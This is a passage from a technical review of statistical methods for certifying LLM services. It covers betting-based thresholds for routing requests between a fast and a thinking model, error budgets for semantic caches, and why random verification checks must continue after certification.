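and 0 otherwise. $A_t$ is 1 if the thinking model ran, and $E_t$ is the loss from using the fast answer, between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\rho_{\min}$ reflects the requests below the threshold that go to the thinking model anyway. The bet against the claim that threshold $u$ is unsafe has wealth

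$$K_t(u) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(u)\,(\varepsilon-Z_i(u))\bigr), \qquad \lambda_i(u)\geq 0.$$

The system uses the highest threshold for which the wealth at that threshold and at every lower one is at least $1/\alpha$. Raising the threshold never lowers the expected loss, so the system can test the thresholds in a fixed order without dividing $\alpha$ among them. If requests are independent and come from one fixed distribution, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the expected loss of the combined system stays at or below $\varepsilon$ at all times.

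Yu and colleagues set the verification probability $\rho_t$ to 70% for the first 200 requests and 5% afterwards. With $\varepsilon = 8\%$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, a threshold that produces no errors qualifies in fewer than 50 requests during this warm-up. With 5% from the start, it would need about 600 requests, because a small verification probability forces small stakes.

The tests used two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one of them a thinking model. On a stream of mostly open-ended instructions, the thinking model answered 19% of requests, and the system used 59% of the tokens the thinking model would have used alone. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, the figures were 47% and 78%. A version with Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound sent nearly every request to the thinking model, and one that counted unchecked answers as correct exceeded the limit. For tasks with checkable answers,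 the tests included only questions that the thinking model had answered correctly, so the results exclude errors that both models make.

On MMLU-Pro and on mathematics problems, the average loss was about 3%, far below the 8% limit. The stakes probably explain much of this gap. At the largest stake the method allows, one detected error below the threshold reduces the wealth by 90%, while each request without one increases it by 0.4%. With 5% verification, the bettor breaks even when the loss is about 3%, so a threshold with a 5% loss tends to lose its certification even though it is below the 8% limit and therefore safe. Halving the largest stake would roughly double the break-even loss.

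#### What the extension to changing data guarantees

When the data change, a higher threshold may look safe while a lower one does not, so the fixed order no longer works. The extension gives every threshold a share of $\alpha$ instead. With 1,001 thresholds and equal shares, each threshold's wealth must reach about 10,000 rather than 10.

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the threshold in use at time $t$, call it $u$, then always satisfies

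$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda_i(u)\,r_i(u)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda_i(u)} \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $r_i(u)$ is the expected loss that $u$ would have caused at request $i$, given everything before it. This is more informative than knowing that the loss was below the limit at some point. But it is an average over past requests weighted by the stakes, and it says nothing about the next one. It also isn't the loss that users experienced, because the system may have used other thresholds earlier.

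The largest stake during the warm-up is about 15 times the largest stake later, so 200 warm-up requests can carry as much weight as 3,000 later ones. Suppose a threshold has a loss of 2% during the warm-up and 10% over the next 1,000 requests, with the stakes at their maximum throughout. The weighted average is 4%, well within the limit of 8%, although the plain average is 8.7% and the current loss is 10%.

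In the paper's test on changing data, the questions became harder over time. B-PAC kept the average loss below 5%, while a threshold calibrated in advance on easier questions did not. But according to the appendix, all experiments used the original fixed-order rule, so this test applied the method for unchanging data to one drifting stream and did not test the extension.

### Semantic caches on drifting streams

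A semantic cache saves a model call by reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. The reused answer is wrong if the two questions need different answers. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) compared caches meant to keep wrong reused answers within an error budget of 0.5%, 1% or 2% of all requests. They tested each budget on three shuffled streams and two drifting ones, for 15 combinations. A cache passed a combination if its error rate over the stream stayed within the budget in every run.

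| Method | How it decides | Combinations passed | Worst error rate, as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | fixed similarity of 0.97 | 9 of 15 | 10.3 |
| Conformal | threshold calibrated on the first 10% of the stream, then frozen | 12 of 15 | 18.0 |
| vCache | separate rule for each stored answer | 14 of 15 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | shared threshold, updated from continuing checks | 15 of 15 | 0.8 |

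The frozen threshold failed on a stream of 45,000 requests sorted by topic. The first tenth of the stream gave little information about later topics, and the method had no way to correct the threshold.

Cui and colleagues' system, Surplus, audits its cache by sending the model 20% of the requests that the cache could answer. If $\phi$ is this share and the audits find $A$ wrong stored answers, Surplus estimates that it has served $A(1-\phi)/\phi$ wrong answers. When the estimated errors exceed the budget, it reuses fewer answers.

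Like the Horvitz–Thompson average, this estimate is unbiased under any drift, but it is not a confidence bound. After 300 wrong answers, its standard error is about 39. The rule that sets the threshold adds a margin for noise but does not control the chance of failure over the whole stream, so the 15 passes are only experimental evidence. An auditor could get a guarantee by applying an empirical-Bernstein bound to the same audits.

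The labels from continuing model calls and the running count of errors partly substitute for each other. Removing either one kept the error rate within budget on the drifting streams, but removing both raised it to 1.2 times the budget on the sorted stream. Caution also reduces cache use. On the sorted stream with a 1% budget, Surplus answered 36% of requests from the cache, compared with 39% for vCache, and both stayed within budget.

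### Why checks must continue after certification

Once a service has its certificate, the operator may want to stop the checks to save money. The record would then look the same whether the service had stayed good or broken down, so the argument at the start of this section applies to every later response. Lowering the verification probability $\pi$ has a similar but milder effect. Detecting a change still takes the same number of checks, so the number of requests served before detection is proportional to $1/\pi$. The table uses the CUSUM e-detector above and a jump to an error rate of 5%. The last column gives the smallest total of staleness and noise for a single look, from the first window formula.

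| Verification probability | Requests before the alarm | Wrong responses before the alarm | Allowance for a sliding window (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,400 | 320 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 32,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 320,000 | 16,000 | 3.4 |
| 0% | no alarm | no limit | no bound |

An operator can choose the floor from such a table by deciding how many wrong responses to tolerate before an alarm. The floor has to apply to every class of traffic, including those with the best record. Calls that the system makes anyway don't replace it. In B-PAC and Surplus, only the random 5% or 20% show whether the answers that look safe are still safe.

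The floor can be well below the rate during certification, because the auditor may raise $\pi_t$ again as soon as she finds an error or sees the alarm account grow. She still needs some checks at the lower rate to detect either.
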